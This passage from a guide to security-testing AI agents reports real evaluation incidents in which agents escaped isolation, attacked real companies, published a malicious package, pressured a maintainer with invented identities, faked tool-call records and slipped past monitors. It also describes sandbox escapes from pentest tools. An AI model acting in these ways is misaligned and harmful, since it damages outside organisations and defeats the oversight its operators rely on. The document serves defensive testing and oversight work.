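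OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server in unintended ways. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the server, OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents reached the internet again by a different route. The people handling the July outage didn't know the significance of the agents' message board, although another team had seen it in late May.

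In September, detection again failed to bring a prompt stop. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a training run in which an agent reached a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught it after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Letting the monitor end the run itself would have avoided most of that delay, but it would also stop some runs because of false alarms.

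Cleanup failed too. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They used it to regain administrator access. Resetting each agent's own sandbox doesn't remove what earlier agents left in a shared service.

OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk tests and is restricting the shared services those tests can reach. It has also added controls to prevent the tested software from changing its own network boundaries. That last change matters most for the control plane, because the other layers offer little protection if an agent can reconfigure them.

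### Incidents in which no barrier broke

The other two organisations' agents reached the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's machines. The prompt told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

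Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents:

- In four runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In another run, the model published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
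- In the last, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

A fourth incident, a break-in in January, went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which suggests that such incidents are rare. But it concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

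The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection open when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

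Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. Part of the count therefore comes from poor separation between runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general network monitoring, after the agents had been active for up to three days.

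| Organisation | Intended access | Actual access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A package server, but not the open internet | The internet, through flaws in that server | Isolation failed |
| Anthropic | The test machines only | The internet, through an open connection | The permission was wider than anyone intended |
| AISI | The internet, for downloading tools | The internet | The permission was intended, but wider than the task needed |

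These failures need different repairs. Trying to connect to an outside server before the first run would have revealed Anthropic's mistake, but it would not have revealed a problem at AISI, where the connection was supposed to work. AISI needed a list of permitted download sites, and it now plans to make testers justify internet access each time. At OpenAI, a direct connection would have failed as intended, but the indirect route through the package server would have stayed open. Only a check that included the server could have found that route, and even that check might have missed it because the agents used flaws that nobody knew about.

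### Why a notice in the prompt doesn't contain a model

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models had described the internet as part of the exercise. It changed its view after a longer investigation, in which Anthropic (2026) reran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points, adding stronger clues that the internet was real. The clues made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

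Anthropic also simulated the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore behave better on a real network, but a tester can't count on it.

Falsely telling a model that it is in a simulation can make harm more likely, because the model then has a reason to dismiss signs of real harm. It can also mislead monitors. One set of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

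Clear limits seem to work better. When Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7's transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked the real company much less often. None of the original prompts had specified which systems were in scope. AISI also hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training.

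Impossible tasks contributed to the trouble at both OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

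A negative test of the control plane deliberately gives the agent a task that the controls should make impossible. If a tester tells the invoice agent to pay €60,000 and the payment limit works, the agent can't do what it was told. A persistent model may then look for a way around the limit. The task should therefore have a permitted way to finish, such as reporting that the payment was refused, and the scoring should count that as success.

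### Automated attackers

Testers increasingly use AI agents as attackers. Ethiack used this approach to find the OpenClaw token flaw in under two hours. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* argues that such agents find flaws that fixed scripts miss, because they adapt to each response and combine small weaknesses into a larger one. They also confirm flaws by exploiting them, which reduces false alarms. Against the invoice agent, an automated attacker might find a session number in the reporting agent's output and try it on the admin console, even if no one had scripted that combination.

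AWS sells a tool of this kind and so has reason to promote it, but it openly acknowledges the tool's limits. The tool starts from a standard list of web application flaws. People still have to add some of the most important tests of an agent's control plane: those for injection that spreads between agents, altered tool arguments, poisoned memory and ways around human approval.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that if 30% of a system's flaws can be found only by attacking the model inside it, a tool that never attacks the model will find at most 70%. One report from their own automated tester confidently described files the tester had never opened, because the evidence from earlier stages no longer fitted in the model's input. They estimate that a model that can hold 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) loses early evidence in under seven stages if each stage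 adds about 28,000. Passing on 1,500-token summaries instead would allow about 19 times as many stages.

Scoring can also mislead when the scoring model can't judge every reply. Suppose an automated attacker makes 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed, 70 fail and 20 produce replies the model can't judge. Counting those 20 as failures gives a success rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 30%. Noumi and colleagues warn that the replies a scorer can't judge are often the most serious, so a person should read them.

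They mainly argue that software outside the model has to enforce an automated attacker's scope and budget. Telling the model in a prompt to attack only the test console doesn't filter the commands that run. The attacker also constantly reads text from its target, and some of that text may be designed to persuade it to ignore its limits. In their design, ordinary code checks each proposed action before it runs and limits how much each tool can be used. For the invoice agent, that code would allow requests to the test console and the test bank and block everything else.

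Dev and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, explain that safeguards made for chatbots are poorly suited to penetration testing agents because those safeguards assume that a person is supervising, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. These agents work alone, read whatever their targets send back and turn their output into commands.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 popular open-source attack agents, with seven language models, against an adversary who controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the tester or the tool. To give the tools a fair chance, the researchers turned on optional sandboxes and guardrails, replaced default passwords and assumed that the tester resets the working environment after each operation.

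The researchers got the agents to run an adversary's code by placing misleading material on the target. This worked almost every time, even with leading models, and didn't require openly planted instructions. In 10 of the 12 tools, they could also take over the tester's own computer. Three of those 10 had no sandbox, so running the code was enough. The other nine tools had a sandbox, but the adversary could escape it in seven of them, usually because the parts of the tool were poorly separated or had more access than they needed. The researchers could also steal secrets, such as the tester's paid API keys for the model, from 11 of the 12 tools.

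The study doesn't cover commercial products, and the two tools that resisted attack may have flaws that the researchers missed. But the result is bad enough that nobody should run an automated attacker on a laptop that also holds production passwords. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the tool as though its model were malicious, which is the assumed-breach approach applied to the tester. The invoice agent's owner should take the same care with old supplier emails, because copying a real mailbox into the test system could expose the attacking agent to a real attack.

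### A pre-test check for the invoice agent

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers who run models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and to keep the keys for the model's service outside it. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, and to let the model try to escape under supervision before the evaluation begins.

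The check below applies these ideas to the invoice agent. It uses a canary, a small server outside the test network that records every contact. A script makes every attempt before the last step, so those results don't depend on how a model interprets the situation.

1. **Test the canary.** Contact it from an ordinary office computer and confirm that the contact appears in its log. Otherwise an empty log could just mean that the canary is broken.
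2. **Try to get out.** Run the script under the agent's own account, in the place where its tools run. It should try to reach the canary directly, through the address lookup system and through every permitted service, including the mail and package servers. The canary's log must stay empty.
3. **Try to reach production.** The script tries to open connections to the live console, the live mail server and the real bank. The firewall should block and log each attempt. A member of staff then presents the test credentials to the live console from an office computer, and the console should refuse them.
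4. **Pay one cent.** The payment should appear in the test bank's records and nowhere in the company's real accounts.
5. **Try to change the test.** Using the agent's account, the script attempts to edit the scope list, network rules, scoring settings and monitor. Every edit should fail.
6. **Trigger the limits.** Set the spending cap to €1 and repeat a paid call until the cap ends the run. Then request a forbidden destination and check that the monitor ends the run as well as sending an alert.
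7. **Press the stop switch.** Do this while the script is sending payments to the test bank, and record when the last one arrives.
8. **Check the cleanup.** Leave a harmless marker phrase in the agent's memory, its working folder and each shared service it can write to. Restore the clean copy, then search all of them for the phrase.
9. **Complete the task by permitted means.** If the correct outcome is a refused payment, check that reporting the refusal counts as success.
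10. **Let the real model try to leave.** Put the whole environment inside a second sandbox with no internet access. Ask the model to look for weaknesses in the configuration and then to attempt an escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person watches throughout.

In the second step, the canary's log is better evidence of whether a request got out than any error message the script receives. Mediafax reports that OpenAI had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

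The test prompt should still list the systems in scope and tell the agent not to contact any others. Anthropic advises phrasing such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the internet is unavailable. The instruction still applies if the isolation is faulty and the agent can reach the internet after all.

Most of the check can run automatically, so repeating it before each test takes little time. The supervised escape attempt takes longer, and the owner might repeat it only when the model or the environment changes. Neither can rule out an unknown flaw of the kind OpenAI's agents found, so the monitor has to stay on, and someone with authority to stop the test has to stay on duty, until the last run ends.

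## Where the tests belong in development and operation

A script can check the invoice agent's whole access matrix in minutes, so developers can run that test after every code change. A manual penetration test takes days or weeks, and most companies can afford only a few. The owner therefore has to decide which tests to run at each stage and what to do if the agent fails one.

### From design to retirement

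| Stage | Tests | Evidence to keep | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Review of the written permissions and threat model | The access matrix, with the name of the person who approved it | Whether to build the agent, and with what authority |
| Every code change | Access matrix, precedence combinations and attempts to change settings, with a script in place of the model | Results linked to the exact version | Accept or reject the change |
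| Every week | Repeated attacks on the real model | Attempts, successes and tool calls for each attack | Carry on or investigate |
| Before release | Penetration test by people, stop drills, disconnected controls | The report, and a retest of each repair | Release, delay, or release with fewer permissions |
| Limited deployment | Daily comparison of the log with the bank's records | Errors, refusals and waiting times | Raise the payment limit, hold it or go back |
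| Operation | Recurring tests, and extra ones after changes | Results for old and new attacks, kept apart | Keep, restrict or stop the agent |
| Retirement | Attempts to use every old credential, and a search for leftover jobs | A refusal from each system | Close the agent's record |

At the design stage, the owner may decide not to build the agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay out €10,000 at a time hardly fits that description. But the agencies also recommend human approval before any high-impact action, so they evidently expect some agents to propose such actions. The invoice agent is easier to justify if a clerk releases every payment and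 nobody adds a way to bypass that step.

The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner reviews its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The log looks normal because the payments carry the agent's identity. An access matrix therefore needs a review date as well as an approver.

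Tests on each code change have to be fast, or developers will look for ways to skip them. Song recommends first testing the ordinary code around the model with canned model replies. A second set of tests runs the real model on 5–15% of the scenarios, always including every safety scenario. Song advises against using a cheaper model for this second set, because models differ in how well they follow instructions. Mock tools should choose their replies based on each call's arguments rather than in a fixed order. With a fixed order, an agent that looks up the supplier before reading the invoice could receive the wrong record and fail needlessly.

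The penetration test should come after the automated tests pass, so that testers don't spend time on flaws a script would find, but early enough to leave time for repairs. It should also include the reporting agent. AWS lists testing each agent in isolation as a common mistake, because doing so misses flaws in how agents trust each other.

For the limited deployment, the owner might start with 20 long-standing suppliers and a €500 limit. If the agent pays 600 invoices without an error, the error rate on such invoices is probably below 0.5%. This is little evidence that the agent can resist attacks, since there may not have been any. The two months are more useful for finding out how often the agent refuses genuine invoices and whether the clerks can keep up with the queue.

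Retirement gets the least attention. The agencies' guidance covers design, development, deployment and operation, and stops there. But an abandoned service account with access to a bank is at least as dangerous as a live one, because nobody is watching it. The tester can check the shutdown as follows:

1. Before the shutdown, use each credential once for something harmless. Otherwise a later refusal might only mean that someone mistyped the token.
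2. After the shutdown, try each credential again at the bank, the mail server, the accounting system, the admin console and the model provider. All of them should refuse.
3. Search for scheduled jobs, then watch for activity until after the next month-end, in case a job runs under someone else's account.
4. Send the reporting agent a message in the invoice agent's name. It should refuse, for the same reason that an abandoned Telegram username should no longer open OpenClaw.
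5. Restore the latest backup on the test system and check that the old account and jobs don't come back with it.

This is easier with a registry of trusted agents, which the agencies recommend at the design stage. They advise comparing it regularly with the agents actually running and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. Removing one entry should then shut the agent out everywhere, and the tester only has to confirm that it did.

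### Changes that call for a retest

A test result applies to the version that the tester attacked. Some changes make most earlier results worthless, and others affect only a few.

| Change | Results that no longer count | Results that mostly still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Repeated attacks, escape attempts, and tests of any judging model that also changed | Scripted tests of permissions, limits, approvals and stops |
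| System prompt | Repeated attacks and routine-task results | The same scripted tests |
| Tool | Matrix rows, precedence and input tests for that tool, repeated attacks, and the stop test for its actions | Login tests and tests of unrelated tools |
| Permission | The matrix, delegation tests and the severity of every open finding | The rate at which attackers manipulate the model, if its input is unchanged |
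| Harness | Nearly everything, including the scripted tests | The threat model, unless the new version adds interfaces |
| Approval rule | Approval, changed-payee and disconnection tests | Login tests and repeated attacks |

Adding a tool affects the repeated attacks because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input. Ending the limited deployment counts as a permission change because the owner raises the limit from €500 to €10,000.

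A new model can also expose a flaw in old code. If the previous model always proposed one payment at a time and the new one proposes several, the harness will run code that has never run in practice. The scripted tests are still sufficient only if they already included several payments at once.

Many of these changes come from outside. Song points out that a provider may retire a model, or another team may revise a policy, without anyone touching the agent's code. Song proposes a release manifest that records the exact prompts, model, tool definitions and other parts that go live together. A forced move to a new model then counts as a release and goes through the same tests. For the control plane, the manifest should also list the harness version, the service account's permissions and the approval rules. Software can compare the manifest with the live system every night and start the relevant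 tests when something differs.

Song also makes the manifest the unit of rollback, so the owner restores all the parts together. Rolling back doesn't undo changes to the agent's memory or the supplier records, and it can bring back a flaw that the newer version fixed. The old version should therefore pass the current tests before it returns to service.

Incidents call for retests even when the agent hasn't changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists serious incidents and failed safety controls among the events that should prompt a new outside review of an AI company.

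### Behavioural contracts and permanent tests

Song's method adapts an older idea from software engineering, design by contract, in which a program states what must be true before and after it runs. A behavioural contract covers one important decision by an agent and has five parts. For the invoice agent's decision to propose a payment, they might be:

- Context: who may ask, and which evidence the agent needs, such as the invoice and the supplier's record.
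- Input: an email with an invoice attached.
- Acceptable outcomes: a proposal in the queue, a refusal that names the missing evidence, or a referral to a clerk.
- Verdict: the procedure that decides whether a run passed, using code where possible and a judging model where necessary.
- Operating limits: caps on time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute prohibitions.

Each rule in the contract has a permanent number, and every scenario and test lists the numbers of the rules it checks. If a supplier's bank details change without authorisation, staff can look up which rule should have prevented the change and whether any test covered that rule.

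Song also distinguishes missing evidence from a confirmed negative. If the payments database times out, the agent doesn't know whether an invoice has been paid. It could pay the supplier twice if it treats the failed lookup as "no earlier payment". Tests should cover both a lookup that finds nothing and one that fails.

There is little evidence for the method. One of Song's two case studies is a small program with no language model in it, and the other uses invented numbers to illustrate the idea. Song acknowledges this and calls for a controlled study. The numbered rules are still worth adopting because they take little effort and make gaps in the tests easy to see.

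They also help turn a finding into a permanent test. Suppose the penetration tester discovers the approval shortcut that checks a supplier's name but not the account number:

1. The tester reduces the attack to one scripted call, a payment of €8,400 to a known supplier at an unknown account, and confirms that the money leaves.
2. The owner identifies the broken rule, or writes one if the contract has a gap.
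3. A developer writes a test that passes only if the test bank records no payment, and a matching one that pays the correct account and must succeed.
4. The developer adds close variants, such as an account number with extra spaces or one that belongs to a different supplier.
5. The new tests run on the old version, where the attack test must fail, and then on the repaired version, where both must pass.
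6. The tests join the set that runs on every code change.

If the finding concerns the model's behaviour, the saved test is a set of emails with varied wording, which is added to the weekly attacks. In Song's scheme, nobody may delete a failing case to get a release approved, and a case can be retired only through a formal review.

Song also hides a protected set of cases from developers so that they can't tune the prompt to pass them, but then adds each repaired case to the same set. Developers have already studied the repaired cases, so those results show whether an old flaw came back, not how the agent handles an unfamiliar attack, and they belong in a separate column from the results on hidden cases.

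### A sample release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that must pass before a version goes live. Combining all the results into one score is dangerous because it can hide serious failures. In Song's invented example, a prompt edit for an agent that moderates product reviews raises the overall pass rate, but the agent now approves 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data. The gate below counts failures like these separately from the rest.

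1. With a script in place of the model, every negative test passes. One unauthorised change to money, permissions, settings, approvals or logs blocks the release.
2. Every positive test passes, so the agent can still do its job.
3. No payment leaves while the approval service, log store or policy service is disconnected.
4. In 20 stop drills, no payment reaches the test bank more than 30 seconds after someone presses the switch.
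5. For each of ten kinds of attack, the real model goes through 1,500 fresh conversations and attempts what the attacker wants in no more than 20 of them.
6. If any of those attempts causes an unauthorised change, the release is blocked, even if the total is below 20.
7. A result that the checker can't classify counts as a failure.

Twenty successes in 1,500 conversations put the 95% upper bound on the success rate just under 2%, assuming the conversations are independent. A smaller test of 300 conversations with at most one success supports the same 2% bound. But a model with a true rate of 0.5%, well under the limit, would fail the smaller test about 44% of the time for each kind of attack and would almost never fail the larger one. The extra conversations mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good release. At the price per run that Cartagena and Teixeira paid, all 15,000 conversations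 would cost about $100, although longer tasks would cost more.

A 2% limit is tolerable here only because a clerk must release each payment. An agent that released payments itself would need a much lower limit.

Song's gate uses a measure called pass^k, the share of cases that an agent passes on all of k runs. If every run passes with probability q, the expected value is q^k. A target of 95% with five runs therefore requires

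q = 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 99%

on each run, which is stricter than it looks. For safety rules, Song requires 100%, which is less strict than it looks. Twenty cases with five clean runs each make 100 runs, and the true failure rate could still be about 3%. A demand for zero failures is convincing for rules that code enforces. For a model's behaviour, it describes the sample.

No person or program trying to pass the gate should be able to edit it. Song applies this rule to automated optimisers, which may not change the criteria used to score them. It applies equally to an AI coding agent told to make failing tests pass, since deleting a test is often the quickest way to remove a failure. The gate's files should be read-only for that agent, and any exception should need approval from a named person outside the development team.

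### How programme metrics mislead

Owners usually want a few numbers that show whether the agent is getting safer, most commonly the exploit success rate, which is the share of attacks that work. Suppose 10 of 50 attacks succeed in the first year, a rate of 20%, and the developers fix all 10 flaws. The next year, testers rerun the 50 attacks, none of which succeed, and add 20 new ones, of which 4 succeed. The combined rate has fallen to 4 in 70, or about 6%, but the rate for the new attacks is still 20%.

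Weak attacks similarly make a defence look stronger than it is. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic used known forms of cheating to test the monitors that watch its models during training, and the monitors reliably caught about 90%. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and keep rewriting its cheats, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. A real attacker would probably do worse than the rewriting model but better than a fixed list of known cheats, so an owner should ask for both figures.

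Detection times usually leave out undetected attacks, so the average can improve when a monitor gets worse. Suppose a monitor catches eight test attacks after 2 minutes each and two after an hour, for an average of 13.6 minutes. If a software update makes it miss the two slow ones, the average drops to 2 minutes. Reporting "eight of ten detected, median 2 minutes" makes the missed attacks visible.

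The number of undetected actions is the hardest to measure, because testers can count only the actions they staged or found in another record. Even a small gap in monitoring can matter a great deal. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors of model reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated that attack and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their tool calls.

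Dehghantanha proposes other metrics that owners can compute from an agent's own records, such as an unsafe action rate. Missing or faked records would distort all of these metrics. For the invoice agent, the bank's records provide an independent count of payments, but no such count exists for the documents the agent reads.

Testers can also check how well the tests work by planting flaws in a test copy of the system. They might remove the account-number check, let the agent write to the policy file, or make an approval reusable. If the tests catch only 15 of 20 planted flaws, a clean result on the real system deserves less confidence. Someone who didn't write the tests should choose the flaws.

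### Requirements and recommendations

NSA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on 30 April. Microsoft's advice on repeat testing is in its *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*. The agencies' guidance, Microsoft's advice and Song's proposal are all non-binding.

| | Six agencies | Microsoft | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to test | "Regular" assessments, including penetration tests | Quarterly for high-risk agents, twice a year for others | On each change and before each release |
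| What triggers extra tests | No fixed list | Significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection | Any change to the release manifest |
| Pass mark | None | None | 100% on safety rules, for example 95% on quality |
| Main strength | Covers permissions, identity, monitoring and human control together | A timetable that a manager can assign | Specific enough to automate |

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures, but they leave the owner to decide what counts as a failure. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This warning is reasonable for a model's behaviour but overstated for a payment limit, which a script can test thoroughly.

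Microsoft's timetable works best as a minimum. If the model changes every month, eight or more changes a year would fall between the quarterly tests, and the extra tests after changes would cover most of them. Microsoft sensibly advises adding new attacks to each round. It then describes an agent as having regressed because it passed at deployment but fails new scenarios after a model update, though the old model might have failed those scenarios too. Running the new cases on both versions, as in Song's approach, shows whether the agent regressed. The page also promotes Microsoft's product for scheduling the scans, but owners can follow the timetable without it.

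Companies that build the most advanced models face stricter rules. Charnock and colleagues cite two American state laws, which are binding, and an EU code, which commits only the companies that sign it:

- Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.
- The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.
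- California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

None of these requires an accounts department to test its invoice agent. The department's duties are more likely to come from payment rules, data protection law and its contract with the bank.

### Who should test

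Developers should run the tests that accompany each code change, because they know the system and can fix a flaw the same day. But they tend to write tests that confirm what the code already does, as OpenClaw's developers did when they wrote a test that treated matching senders by username as correct. Someone from accounts should therefore approve the access matrix that the developers use to derive the expected results.

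An internal red team has more distance and knows how the business works, including which supplier a clerk would never question. But it may answer to the same managers who want the release. Outsiders are less exposed to that pressure, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for outside assessment. However, outsiders know less about the system and can examine only what their contract allows.

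Embedded assessments are meant to solve that problem at AI companies by giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. In the first, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting in an agent's environment made its traffic appear to come from a different source, so the monitors skipped it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed calls made by subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day. Testing the model through its public interface would not have revealed either flaw.

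METR and Redwood's later investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in model fees.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues want such teams to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. Testing the monitoring, permissions and security controls is control-plane testing on a much larger system than the invoice agent.

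Access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what evaluators may publish, and the terms have varied widely:

- For an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to non-public information without requiring approval of the text. METR states that, except where the report notes it, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.
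- In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.
- Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

The last of these is the best model, although people could disagree about what counts as "commercially sensitive". Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control, state whether any redaction affects their conclusions, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

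Evaluators who share an office with a company for years may grow sympathetic to it or hope for a job there. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods, staff rotation, and reviews by colleagues who don't work on site. These measures are hard to apply while so few people are qualified.

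A company with one invoice agent can write some of the same terms into an ordinary penetration-testing contract instead of having a resident inspector. The testers should see the live permissions as well as the test copy, and their fee shouldn't depend on the result. Their report should go to someone who doesn't manage the developers, such as the finance director. The company should also ask a lawyer how to handle the report, since a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.
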